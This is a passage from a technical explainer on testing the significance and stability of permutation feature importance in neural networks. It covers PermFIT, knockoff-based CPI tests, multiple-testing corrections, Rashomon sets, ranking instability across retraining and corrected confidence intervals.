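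PermFIT needs only one fitted model per fold, but for neural networks, Mi and colleagues made each model an ensemble of up to 100 networks. Five folds therefore require training up to 500 networks. On real data, they also repeated the whole procedure 100 times and reported the median p-value.

They tested PermFIT on simulated data with 100 features, five of which mattered. With 1,000 rows and uncorrelated features, the networks' false-positive rate was 5.4 percent, close to the intended 5. For useless features that had a correlation of 0.8 with useful ones, the rate was 18.8 percent with 1,000 rows and 20.7 percent with 5,000, so more data did not help. With 300 rows and uncorrelated features, the rate was still about 5 percent, but PermFIT detected each of the two features that acted only through an interaction in only about half of the simulations. A feature that isn't significant in a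 small dataset may therefore still be important.

*A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers* (Zou, Xenakis and colleagues, 2025) extends PermFIT to data with more features than rows. The extended method, HdFIT, ranks the biomarkers by a simple linear regression and keeps a fixed number of them. It then runs PermFIT on those and trains a final network on the features with p-values below 0.1.

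In the main simulation, 10 biomarkers and 10 clinical or behavioral features affected the outcome. Each dataset had 500 rows, 50 of them for testing, and HdFIT kept 80 biomarkers. The table gives the mean squared error for nonlinear outcomes. The lasso is a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero.

| Number of features | Lasso | Networks with all features | Networks after PermFIT | Networks after HdFIT |
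|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 73.0 | 86.0 | 35.7 | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 90.2 | not feasible | not feasible | 41.9 |

With linear outcomes the lasso did better than HdFIT at every size, for example 1.30 against 1.66 with 500 features.

The comparison measures prediction error, so it doesn't show how often HdFIT flags useless features. It probably flags too many. With 10,000 features, at least 70 of the 80 biomarkers that pass screening are useless, and they passed because they happened to track the outcome best in the 450 training rows. PermFIT's held-out folds come from the same rows and contain the same coincidences, so a useless biomarker's real values can predict better than shuffled ones. Screening on separate rows would prevent this.

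Zou and colleagues also predicted the number of decayed areas on the teeth of 288 children from 9 personal features and the abundance of 417 species of mouth bacteria. The mean squared error was 79.6 with all features, 64.5 with the 43 that PermFIT selected and 39.8 with the 19 that HdFIT selected. The two methods had 10 selected features in common. The test set had only 25 children and was probably unusual. HdFIT's predictions had a correlation of 0.637 with the real counts, which leaves at least 59 percent of the variance unexplained. In the full group, that share of the variance would be a mean squared error of about 137, so the counts must have varied much less in the test set.

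*An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Biomarker Discovery* describes another extension of PermFIT, to survival times. This version measures the loss by how often the model ranks patients' survival times in the wrong order.

### Comparing a feature with a realistic copy

The conditional predictive impact (CPI) test, from Watson and Wright's *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019), avoids the implausible rows that shuffling creates. It replaces the feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same relationships with the other features as the original. A program generates the knockoff without using the outcome, so the knockoff holds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts no better with the real feature than with the knockoff.

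The analyst trains the model once, computes each held-out row's loss with the real feature and with the knockoff, and runs a paired t-test on the differences. For small samples, Watson and Wright instead use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels "real" and "knockoff" within each row's pair of losses and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. Even 250,000 rounds of swapping are feasible because they need no new predictions.

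Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 rows with ten correlated features. For networks with 20 hidden units, CPI kept false positives at the intended 5 percent, and its power reached 100 percent for linear and nonlinear outcomes. In a related comparison, LOCO produced too many false positives with networks on nonlinear data. A likely reason is that LOCO compares two separately trained networks, one of which may be better by chance, and a test based on the rows alone treats that difference as real.

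CPI depends on the quality of the knockoffs, and no method can generate good ones efficiently for every kind of data. Generating them can also be slow. It took about 49 hours for a dataset of 13,064 genes. The test in *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) has weaker requirements. For continuous features, it needs only the expected value of a feature given the others. It also works with any trained model without setting aside test rows.

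The next table compares the training costs, using the 25-minute network from the earlier example. Scoring and generating knockoffs take additional time.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Training runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMP, 100 shuffles | No feature is related to the outcome | 101 | 1.8 days |
| Target permutation test, 200 shuffles | No feature is related to the outcome | 201 | 3.5 days |
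| PermFIT, five folds, one network each | Shuffling the feature makes no difference | 5 | 2.1 hours |
| PermFIT, five folds, 100 networks each | Shuffling the feature makes no difference | 500 | 8.7 days |
| CPI, one held-out set | The real feature is no better than its knockoff | 1 | 25 minutes |

### Testing many features at once

If an analyst tests 200 features at the 5 percent level and none of them matters, the expected number of false positives is 200 × 0.05 = 10. If 20 features matter and the test detects all of them, the other 180 still produce about 9 false positives, so nearly a third of the 29 significant features do not matter.

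Holm's procedure, which Neuhof and Benjamini used for ranks, limits the chance of getting any false positives. With 200 features, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. In a study of kidney cancer with 118 proteins, Mi and colleagues found a p-value of 0.000013 for the protein INPP4B. Multiplied by 118, this is 0.0015, so the result would still be significant after the correction.

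The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. The analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200. The k features with the smallest p-values are then significant. For example, the analyst can declare 20 features significant only if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.005. Watson and Wright used this procedure with a random forest to test 2,609 sets of genes for a link to an aggressive type of breast cancer. They found 660 significant sets, of which about 33 would be false positives at a false discovery rate of 5 percent.

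Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate in exploratory work and using Holm's stricter procedure to confirm findings. They also mention the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which remains valid however the tests depend on one another. For 200 features, its thresholds are about one-sixth of Benjamini-Hochberg's.

These corrections add a lot of computation to tests that retrain on shuffled outcomes. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which can't pass a threshold of 0.00025. Reaching that threshold takes 3,999 shuffles, or about 79 days in the worked case. PIMP's fitted curve can give smaller p-values from 100 shuffles, but those p-values depend on the shape of the curve far beyond any observed null score.

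Reporting a p-value of zero hides this limit. A useless feature has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100 of its null scores. Among 200 useless features, about two would get a p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction. This is why Phipson and Smyth warn that understated p-values can have serious consequences in multiple testing.

### Why tiny effects become significant

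PermFIT and CPI divide the average rise in loss by s/√n, so the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of rows even if the importance stays the same. Suppose a network correctly predicts that the outcome rises by b for each unit of x, where x is independent of the other features and both x and the remaining error have variance 1. The importance is 2b². For small b, the rise in loss has a standard deviation of about 2√2·b from row to row, so

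test statistic ≈ 2b²/(2√2·b/√n) = b√n/√2.

With b = 0.001 and 1,000 rows, the statistic is 0.02 and the effect is undetectable. With 10 million rows, the statistic is 2.2 (p = 0.013), so the feature is significant even though shuffling it raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.000002. Correcting for 200 features makes little difference, because an importance of about 0.000005 would still be significant.

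On a dataset of this size, the analyst should decide beforehand the smallest importance that would matter in practice and test whether the score exceeds that threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, the statistic becomes (importance − 0.01)/(s/√n). The analyst can instead compare 0.01 directly with a lower confidence limit, which Watson and Wright provide for CPI.

The very small standard errors on large datasets reflect only the variation from the choice of rows, not the variation between training runs. In the example of the two identical temperature sensors, a row-by-row test on 10 million rows would give x₁ a p-value of practically zero if the network used x₁, but would find no evidence that x₁ had any importance if the network used only x₂.

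## How rankings change when the network is trained again

When a network is trained again on the same rows with a different seed, its error will usually be almost the same, but its features may rank quite differently by permutation importance. Scoring more rows or adding shuffles makes each ranking more precise but doesn't bring the two rankings closer together, because the two networks rely on the features to different degrees.

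### What differs between training runs

A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training rows. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them, and a new seed changes that selection. The training rows themselves may also differ if the analyst draws a new sample or splits the data differently.

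Studies differ in what they change between training runs. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), which examines networks for molecular data, the runs differed only in starting weights and dropout. The dataset was small enough that each training step used every row, so row order had no effect. Many other experiments change the seed and the split together, which measures the total variation but not how much comes from each. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) separates the effect of the sample from the randomness of training, for LOCO and one other importance measure. It attributes a difference between networks and random forests to the networks' greater sensitivity to their starting weights.

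Equally accurate networks can rely on different features because all combinations of features that give the same predictions on the training rows have the same loss.

### Two copies of one feature

Take the two identical temperature sensors again, with variance 1 and an outcome equal to x₁. Every model of the form

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

predicts perfectly, whatever the value of a. Because the model is exactly right, the formula 2b²·Var(x) gives an importance of 2a² for x₁ and 2(1 − a)² for x₂.

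| a | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

At a = 0.9, x₁ looks 81 times as important as x₂, and at a = 0.1 the reverse is true. The two models are equally good, so no amount of held-out data can show that one is better. The importance of the pair is 2 in every case, and only how it is split between the sensors is arbitrary.

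When two inputs are always equal, the starting weights determine how the network divides the weight between them. In the simplest network, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes while the sum moves toward 1. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end up at 0.7 and 0.3, which gives importances of 0.98 and 0.18. A seed that swaps the starting weights reverses the ranking. Half of all seeds rank x₁ first, whatever the spread of the starting weights, but a wider spread makes the final weights more unequal. The final w₁ typically lies between 0.43 and 0.57 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and between 0.15 and 0.85 if it is 0.5.

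The same argument applies to the first layer of a deeper network. The order of the rows can't favor either sensor, because every batch affects both in the same way. Penalizing large weights or applying dropout to the inputs pushes the two weights toward equality, so the variation between seeds also depends on the training settings.

Duplicate features in real data are rarely identical. If the sensors have a correlation of 0.99, training does correct the difference between their weights, but 199 times as slowly as it corrects the sum. (For a correlation of ρ, the ratio is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).) If training stops when the loss levels off, much of the initial difference between the weights may remain.

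The error gives little warning of this. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ plus noise of variance 1. The best model uses x₁ alone and has an expected squared error of 1. A model with a = 0.1 has an error of 1.016. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a formula for the importance of a feature in any linear model with coefficients b:

importance of xⱼ = 2bⱼ × [Cov(y, xⱼ) − Σ over i ≠ j of bᵢ·Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)].

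For the model with a = 0.1, this gives 0.02 for x₁ and 1.60 for x₂. A model within 2 percent of the lowest possible error can therefore rely almost entirely on the wrong sensor.

If two good models put a pair of features in opposite orders, no method can produce a ranking that stays the same after retraining and is right about both models, unless it lets the two features tie. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and a computer has checked the proof.

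### The range of importance among good models

Breiman called the existence of many good models for the same data the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues, the Rashomon set for a class of models, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and a margin ε contains every model f in the class for which

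expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε.

Model class reliance is the range from a feature's lowest to its highest importance among the good models in a class. A high minimum means that all of these models rely heavily on the feature, and a low maximum means that none of them do. A wide range means that accuracy alone doesn't determine how important the feature is.

The range has some width even without correlated features. Suppose a feature has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the others, and has the coefficient b in the best linear model, whose loss is L. If the Rashomon set allows losses up to a fraction ε higher, Dong and Rudin's results give a range of

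2b² ± 2b√(εL).

With L = 1 and a tolerance of 5 percent, a feature with b = 1 has an importance between 1.55 and 2.45. For b = 0.2, the range is −0.01 to 0.17, so some good models gain nothing from the feature.

Dong and Rudin computed such ranges for logistic regressions that predict whether a driver will accept a coupon for a coffee shop, using survey data from 752 people. They expressed importance as a ratio, where 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

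| Feature | Lowest importance | Highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Coffee shop is in the same direction | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Driving with friends | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Drinking coffee ranks first in every good model because its lowest importance is higher than any other feature's highest. The next three features each have an importance range that overlaps with its neighbor's, so their order may depend on the model.

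Unlike separate ranges, a plot of two features' importances with one point per model shows which values can occur together. Dong and Rudin also studied models that predict whether 7,214 defendants in Florida committed another crime within two years. In both logistic regressions and decision trees, some good models did not rely on race, and race tended to be important only in models that relied less on prior criminal history. An analyst who found one accurate model that used race could not conclude that accurate prediction required it.

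Fisher and colleagues gave methods for calculating the range for linear models and some nonlinear ones, but in 2019 they described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. It is hard because the analyst must find which of the good networks rely least and most on a feature, and ordinary training can't even guarantee finding the network with the lowest loss.

Researchers have since solved the problem for simpler models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree of limited size and uses that list to find the range of importance. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) handles models that add up one curve per feature. It finds the lowest importance by linear programming and the highest by mixed-integer programming, a slower method in which some variables must be whole numbers.

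For neural networks, researchers can only sample the set of good models, according to the review *VAR* (2025). The method in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) starts from a trained model, which may be a network, and searches for other good models near it. Another approach is to train many networks and keep those whose performance is close enough to the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) does this with several tolerances and compares feature scores among the remaining networks, although a strict tolerance sometimes leaves fewer than two networks to compare.

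The sampled range is usually too narrow because a sample can't contain values beyond the true limits. If an analyst trains 20 networks with different seeds, the next one has a 2 in 21 chance of giving a feature an importance outside the range of the first 20. Some good models may never appear. In the sensor example, a = 2 predicts perfectly, but training would produce it only if the starting weights differed by 3. Retraining shows what a particular training procedure tends to produce, which is the right information for learner importance, but it can't prove that every accurate network must use a feature.

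### Rashomon sets on resampled data

The Rashomon set of good models can change a great deal with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples, with replacement, from an artificial dataset of 124 rows. The number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of the feature X₂ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not need it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model depended on it.

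Their remedy, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the sets from many resamples:

1. Draw a resample of the rows.
2. Find every model whose loss on the resample is within ε of the lowest.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models, and record the share of models in which it is at most k.
4. Repeat for many resamples and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of k gives a full distribution, and the analyst can read a median or a likely range from it. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. For example, suppose one resample has 10 good models, 5 of which give the feature an importance of at most 0.2, and another has 10,000, of which 9,000 do. The distribution at k = 0.2 is then (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. Pooling all the models would give about 0.9, because the first resample would barely affect the result.

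Donnelly and colleagues prove that their estimate converges as the number of resamples grows. They also applied the method to human immune cells and identified a gene, LINC00486, that researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV.

The second step requires the complete Rashomon set, which is available for small decision trees but not for networks. An analyst could approximate it by training several networks on each resample and keeping those that perform well. This would weight each network by how often training produces it, giving a different distribution that is arguably more relevant to learner importance. Training the 25-minute network from the earlier example with 10 seeds on each of 100 resamples would take about 17 days.

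### How to measure agreement between rankings

Spearman's correlation compares two complete rankings. For p features without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(p(p² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. It is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders.

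Other measures use only the top k features. The Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. If two top-five lists share three features, it is 3/7, or 0.43. Average overlap also accounts for order within the lists. It is the fraction of features the lists share, averaged over the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top k.

The measures can give very different results. The table compares three rankings of ten features against the order A B C D E F G H I J.

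| Second ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Jaccard, top 3 | Average overlap, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E F G H I J | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A B C J I H G F E D | 0.32 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| D E F A B C G H I J | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last ranking has a much higher Spearman correlation with the original than the one above it does, although its top three features are all different from the original's. A scientist who plans to follow up only the top features should use a top-k measure and choose k in advance.

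Overlap also depends on the number of features. For the top k of p features, two random rankings have an expected average overlap of (k + 1)/(2p), which is 0.42 for the top ten of 13 features and 0.0004 for the top ten of 13,000. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be barely better than chance with 13 features but far better than chance with 13,000.

### Experiments with retrained networks

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared many importance methods on public tabular datasets, including permutation importance on retrained networks. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70 percent training rows and 30 percent test rows. For each split, they trained a new network with two hidden layers and ranked the features. They then compared the top ten features between runs by average overlap.

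Methods applied to networks were among the least consistent on average. Permutation importance was among the most consistent methods when Gan and colleagues applied it to random forests, so shuffling is unlikely to be the main cause of the networks' instability. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other combination of method and model was below 0.3.

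The networks were fairly accurate on most datasets, and Gan and colleagues found no general association between accuracy and the stability of rankings, so poor predictions don't explain the result either. Models that made nearly the same predictions could still rank features differently. Two kinds of linear classifier agreed on about 92 percent of predictions, but the average overlap between their lists of the top ten features was 0.34.

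The training was unusually short, which may have made the networks' rankings look less stable. For classification, Gan and colleagues went through the training rows only twice, in batches of ten. On a dataset of 841 rows, that is about 118 weight updates, so the starting weights may still have had a strong influence. Each run also used a different set of training rows, sharing about 70 percent of them with any other run, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the variation came from the seed. Gan and colleagues report higher stability for regression than for classification, but several of their regression datasets have 13 features or fewer, and with so few features the stability expected by chance is high.

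Most other recent experiments on retrained networks use SHAP values instead of permutation importance. In the sensor example, the average absolute SHAP value of x₁ is proportional to a, and its permutation importance is proportional to a². Both methods rank the features in the same order, but at a = 0.9 the ratio between the features' scores is 9 for SHAP and 81 for permutation importance. SHAP experiments are therefore informative about permutation rankings, but less informative about the size of permutation scores.

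In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) used 5,964 medical shipments with 47 features to train networks and other models to predict whether a shipment traveled by air or by land and sea. They computed SHAP rankings for 20 seeds, each with a new data split, and compared all 190 pairs of runs. The top-five lists of a baseline network had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.38, or slightly fewer than three shared features, compared with about 0.06 for two random lists. Two kinds of tree ensemble averaged 0.80 and 0.76, or more than four shared features.

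Results differed when stability was measured by Spearman's correlation over all 47 features. Logistic regression was the most stable model, with an average of 0.917, while the tree ensembles averaged only 0.76 to 0.79. Balfaqih and Arief explain that the ensembles gave many features scores close to zero, and the order of those features was mostly noise. A high correlation over the whole list is therefore weak evidence that the top of the ranking is stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation between seeds of 0.909 for a network and 0.990 for a random forest on elite football data. These figures have the same limitation, but they show that rankings from retrained networks can be similar overall.

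Caraker and colleagues looked at whether pairs of features kept the same order between runs. Their main dataset has 30 measurements of tumor cells from 569 patients, which makes 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if the two features swapped order in more than 10 percent of comparisons between runs. Across 20 networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable, compared with 37 percent for boosted trees.

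Noise in the scores could change the rankings even if every network were identical. Caraker and colleagues tested this by computing the SHAP values of one fixed network 20 times with different random samples. Only 11 percent of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from training, although the split between training and test rows also varied between runs. For boosted trees, keeping the split fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37 to 23 percent. They did not report the same comparison for networks.

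They also tested permutation importance, but only on tree models, where 91 percent of pairs were unstable, compared with 41 percent for SHAP. Some of this instability may be noise from scoring small test sets. Many of the 30 measurements also contain overlapping information, so a model can often predict well without any one of them, and the order of scores close to zero is largely random. An analyst can measure the scoring noise by scoring one fixed network several times, with new shuffles and different held-out rows. Only disagreement beyond that level reflects differences between networks.

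Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, used far more seeds, but with random forests and their built-in importance scores. They found that changing the seed altered both the accuracy and the feature rankings. They then left out one subject at a time, trained up to 400 forests with different seeds on the rest, and combined the rankings from the forests that predicted the left-out subject correctly. They tried between 50 and 1,000 forests, and the combined ranking stopped changing at about 400.

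This means that the average had settled, but individual forests may still have disagreed, just as the average of 400 coin tosses is stable although each toss is unpredictable. Keeping only the forests that were right about one subject also favors some that were right by luck. Vos and colleagues provide good evidence that one seed is too few, but their figure of 400 doesn't directly apply to neural networks.

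Gyawali, Liu and colleagues ran an earlier experiment on images, reported in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022). They trained a network five times from different starting weights on each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They scored every pixel with three methods other than permutation importance and found little correlation between the scores from different runs.

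The scores varied most for pixels that had weak effects or were strongly correlated with others. But Gyawali and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of a pixel's score divided by its average, and this ratio tends to be high when the average is low. The result for correlated pixels is therefore more informative, and it fits the sensor example. Neighboring pixels carry much of the same information, so images are a harder test than most tables.

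### Why top ranks can be stable while middle ranks are not

How often two features change order depends on the gap between their average importances and how much that gap varies between runs. Let Δ be the average gap and σ the standard deviation of the gap across training runs. If the gap is roughly normal, a single run reverses the average order with probability p = Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs order the features differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

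| Δ/σ | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In many datasets, a few features have large, well-separated importances while many others have similar, moderate ones. Suppose the top three features have average importances of 3, 2 and 1.5, and the next ten are spaced evenly from 0.60 down to 0.42. If each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation σ of 0.14. The second and third features then swap places in about one run in 5,000. Neighbors in the group of ten swap in 44 percent of runs, and even the first and last swap in 10 percent. A feature's rank depends on how many others score above it, so a feature in the middle of the group can easily move several places.

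Even the top-ranked features can change order when the network is trained again. In the tumor data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 40 percent of comparisons between networks. Correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 had clearly different importances, and their order differed in only 2 percent of comparisons between boosted-tree models. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although some features were strongly correlated.

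One recommended test uses at least five training runs. For each pair of features, the analyst divides the average gap in importance, Δ, by its standard error, σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across M runs. If the result is below 1.96, the analyst treats the order as unsettled. The test concerns the average order, so it becomes easier to pass as the number of runs grows. With Δ/σ = 0.5 and 25 runs, the result is 2.5 and the pair passes, but any single network still has about a 31 percent chance of putting the two features in the wrong order. An analyst who has only one network should therefore use Δ/σ, which takes a few extra training runs to estimate.

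## What agreement between cross-validation folds shows

Cross-validation trains several networks, so an analyst who has used it already has some evidence about the effects of retraining. Analysts often justify analyzing only one of these networks by saying that the results varied only slightly between folds. This can mean that the networks had similar accuracy, made similar predictions or ranked the features similarly, and each of these supports a different conclusion.

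Similar accuracy across folds shows that the training procedure works reliably and that the estimated error doesn't depend on one lucky split, but it reveals almost nothing about the features. If one network puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the identical temperature sensors and another puts 0.1 and 0.9, their errors are the same but their feature rankings are reversed. Even so, accuracy is often the only thing compared across folds. Liu and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to assess the accuracy of their drug network, but ranked its 1,412 features with a single network. *Identification of Protein Complexes by Integrating Protein Abundance and Interaction Features* describes shuffling each feature 50 times, but only on the deep network that performed best.

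Similar predictions are stronger evidence than similar error, because networks with equal error can be wrong about different rows. But importance also depends on the predictions made after a feature's values are shuffled, and the networks may disagree on those.

Similar importance rankings across cross-validation folds are the most direct evidence that one network's ranking is typical. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the networks from different folds have so much in common.

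### Shared rows, seeds and imputed values

With K folds, each training set leaves out one fold and contains K − 1 of them. Any two training sets have K − 2 folds in common, so the share of rows they have in common is

(K − 2)/(K − 1).

If a feature's importance responds to the training rows roughly as an average does, with each row moving it a little, then the rows that two training sets share move both scores equally. Only the remaining 1/(K − 1) of each training set can make the scores differ. The typical difference between them is therefore 1/√(K − 1) times what it would be for two networks trained on separate data.

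| Folds | Training rows shared by two networks | Typical difference, relative to separate data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.23 |

Switching from five folds to ten usually increases agreement between folds because the training sets overlap more, even though the training procedure is no more stable. Using two folds avoids this overlap, but each network then trains on only half the data.

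Using the same seed for every fold can also hide variation caused by the starting weights. Many programs reset the seed to the same value at the start of each fold, so every network begins with the same weights. With the identical sensors, the starting weights alone determine which sensor ranks first, so every fold would rank them the same way, even though another seed could reverse the order.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If the analyst fills in missing values once, before splitting the data, all the folds share the same guesses. In simulations with boosted trees and linear models, Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, found that filling in values once made confidence intervals for importance too narrow. In most cases, only multiple imputation, which creates several completed tables and combines their results, came close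 to the intended reliability. They also deleted 40 percent of the values in data on 1,599 red wines and replaced them with column averages. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, fell drastically.

Each network is usually scored on its own held-out fold, so with 1,000 rows and ten folds, each network's importance scores come from a different set of 100 rows. Noise in these scores can make similar networks appear to disagree.

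Results may vary little on very large datasets. *AICO* (2025) presents a significance test that compares a feature's real values with reference values. In a simulation with neural networks and 1.5 million rows, using five folds gave similar results to using a single split. Irrelevant features were found significant slightly more often with five folds, possibly because one of the five networks occasionally fitted poorly.

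### Intervals for learner importance

Molnar and colleagues estimate learner importance by training m models on different random subsets of the rows, scoring each model on the rows it didn't train on, and averaging the m scores. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores. If every model had its own fresh data, the standard error of the average would be s/√m. With a single dataset, the models share rows and this figure is too small. Molnar and colleagues use a correction from Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, which replaces 1/m with a larger number:

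standard error = s × √(1/m + test rows/training rows).

The 95 percent interval is the average plus or minus the standard error times a value from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

For ten splits that each use 90 percent of the rows for training, 1/m is 0.1 and the added term is 1/9. The total is 0.211, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.11, or 1.45. If a feature's average importance is 0.50 and s is 0.08, the uncorrected interval is 0.44 to 0.56 and the corrected one is 0.42 to 0.58. With more splits the corrected standard error falls, from 0.46s with ten to 0.39s with 25, but it stays above s/3. This limit is appropriate because repeatedly splitting the same table can't keep adding new information.

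The correction comes from a short argument. If the scores from m splits each have variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). The observed variance s² underestimates v, because whatever moves all the scores together doesn't appear as spread between them. Its expected value is v(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other gives

variance of the average = s² × (1/m + ρ/(1 − ρ)), on average.

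ρ is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio assume that the loss on a row depends on that row and hardly at all on which rows trained the model. Under that assumption, the scores are correlated only because the randomly chosen test sets overlap, and ρ equals the fraction of all rows that each test set contains. For a 90/10 split, ρ is 0.1 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/9.

Nadeau and Bengio call this approximation "gross" and expect it to work best for models that are not too flexible for the amount of training data. In their simulations with 90/10 splits, the actual correlation was close to 0.1 for the error of a linear regression and about 0.17 for that of a regression tree on one dataset of 200 rows. With ten splits, the tree's correlation would require a standard error 20 percent larger than the approximation gives. Nadeau and Bengio did not test neural networks, but the approximation is doubtful for large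 ones because they are so flexible.

They also prove that no general formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from the losses on such splits. All the splits come from one table, so their spread doesn't measure how far the table as a whole differs from the population.

### How well the intervals work

Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data by counting how often a 95 percent interval contained the true learner importance. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times with 15 models per interval, drawing training sets either with replacement (bootstrapping) or without it (subsampling). The table gives the results for 1,000 rows and a nonlinear outcome.

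| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 25% | 67% | 21% | 59% |
| Random forest | 41% | 89% | 38% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 58% | 97% | 46% | 92% |

When each model had fresh data, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time for all three. The correction is worth using, but the corrected intervals often have coverage below 95 percent, and the experiment included no neural networks.

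Linear regression surprisingly did worst, even though it is the most stable of the three. A likely reason is that a row that happens to exaggerate a feature's effect raises the importance score in every split. It increases the fitted coefficient when it is in the training set and the measured score when it is in the test set. The resulting errors are all in the same direction, so the spread between splits doesn't show them. This problem isn't specific to linear models, so intervals for networks may also be too narrow.

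When Molnar and colleagues increased the number of models from 2 to 30, coverage worsened, and the intervals narrowed little after about 20 models. They suggest 10 to 20 models, with about 15 as a default. Nadeau and Bengio likewise found that more than 15 splits added little power to their tests. Burk and colleagues cite a large comparison of interval methods, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), which recommends 25 splits with 90 percent of the rows for training. Their software warns users who request a corrected interval with fewer than ten splits.

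These numbers are for independent random splits. In K-fold cross-validation the test sets never overlap, so the argument behind the correction doesn't strictly apply and the correction is only a rule of thumb. With five folds, the correction multiplies the standard error by 1.5. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) develops intervals for K-fold cross-validation and includes neural networks in its experiments, but the intervals are for a model's error rather than for feature importance.

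An analyst with enough computing time can avoid overlapping data. Nadeau and Bengio propose randomly dividing the table into two halves, running the whole procedure separately on each, and comparing the two averages. They repeat this with about ten different divisions. This tends to overestimate the variance, because each model trains on less than half the data, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. With 15 splits in each half, ten divisions would require 300 training runs.

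Molnar and colleagues show how averaging can change which features appear important. They used random forests to predict heart disease in 918 patients and scored the features by conditional permutation. A single forest and the average of 15 agreed on the two most important features, the slope of a segment of the heart trace and the type of chest pain. Cholesterol and the resting heart trace ranked next in the single forest, whereas sex and another measurement from the exercise test ranked next in the average. Only the top two features had intervals that excluded zero, so anyone who used the single forest to explain the role of cholesterol would have been interpreting noise.

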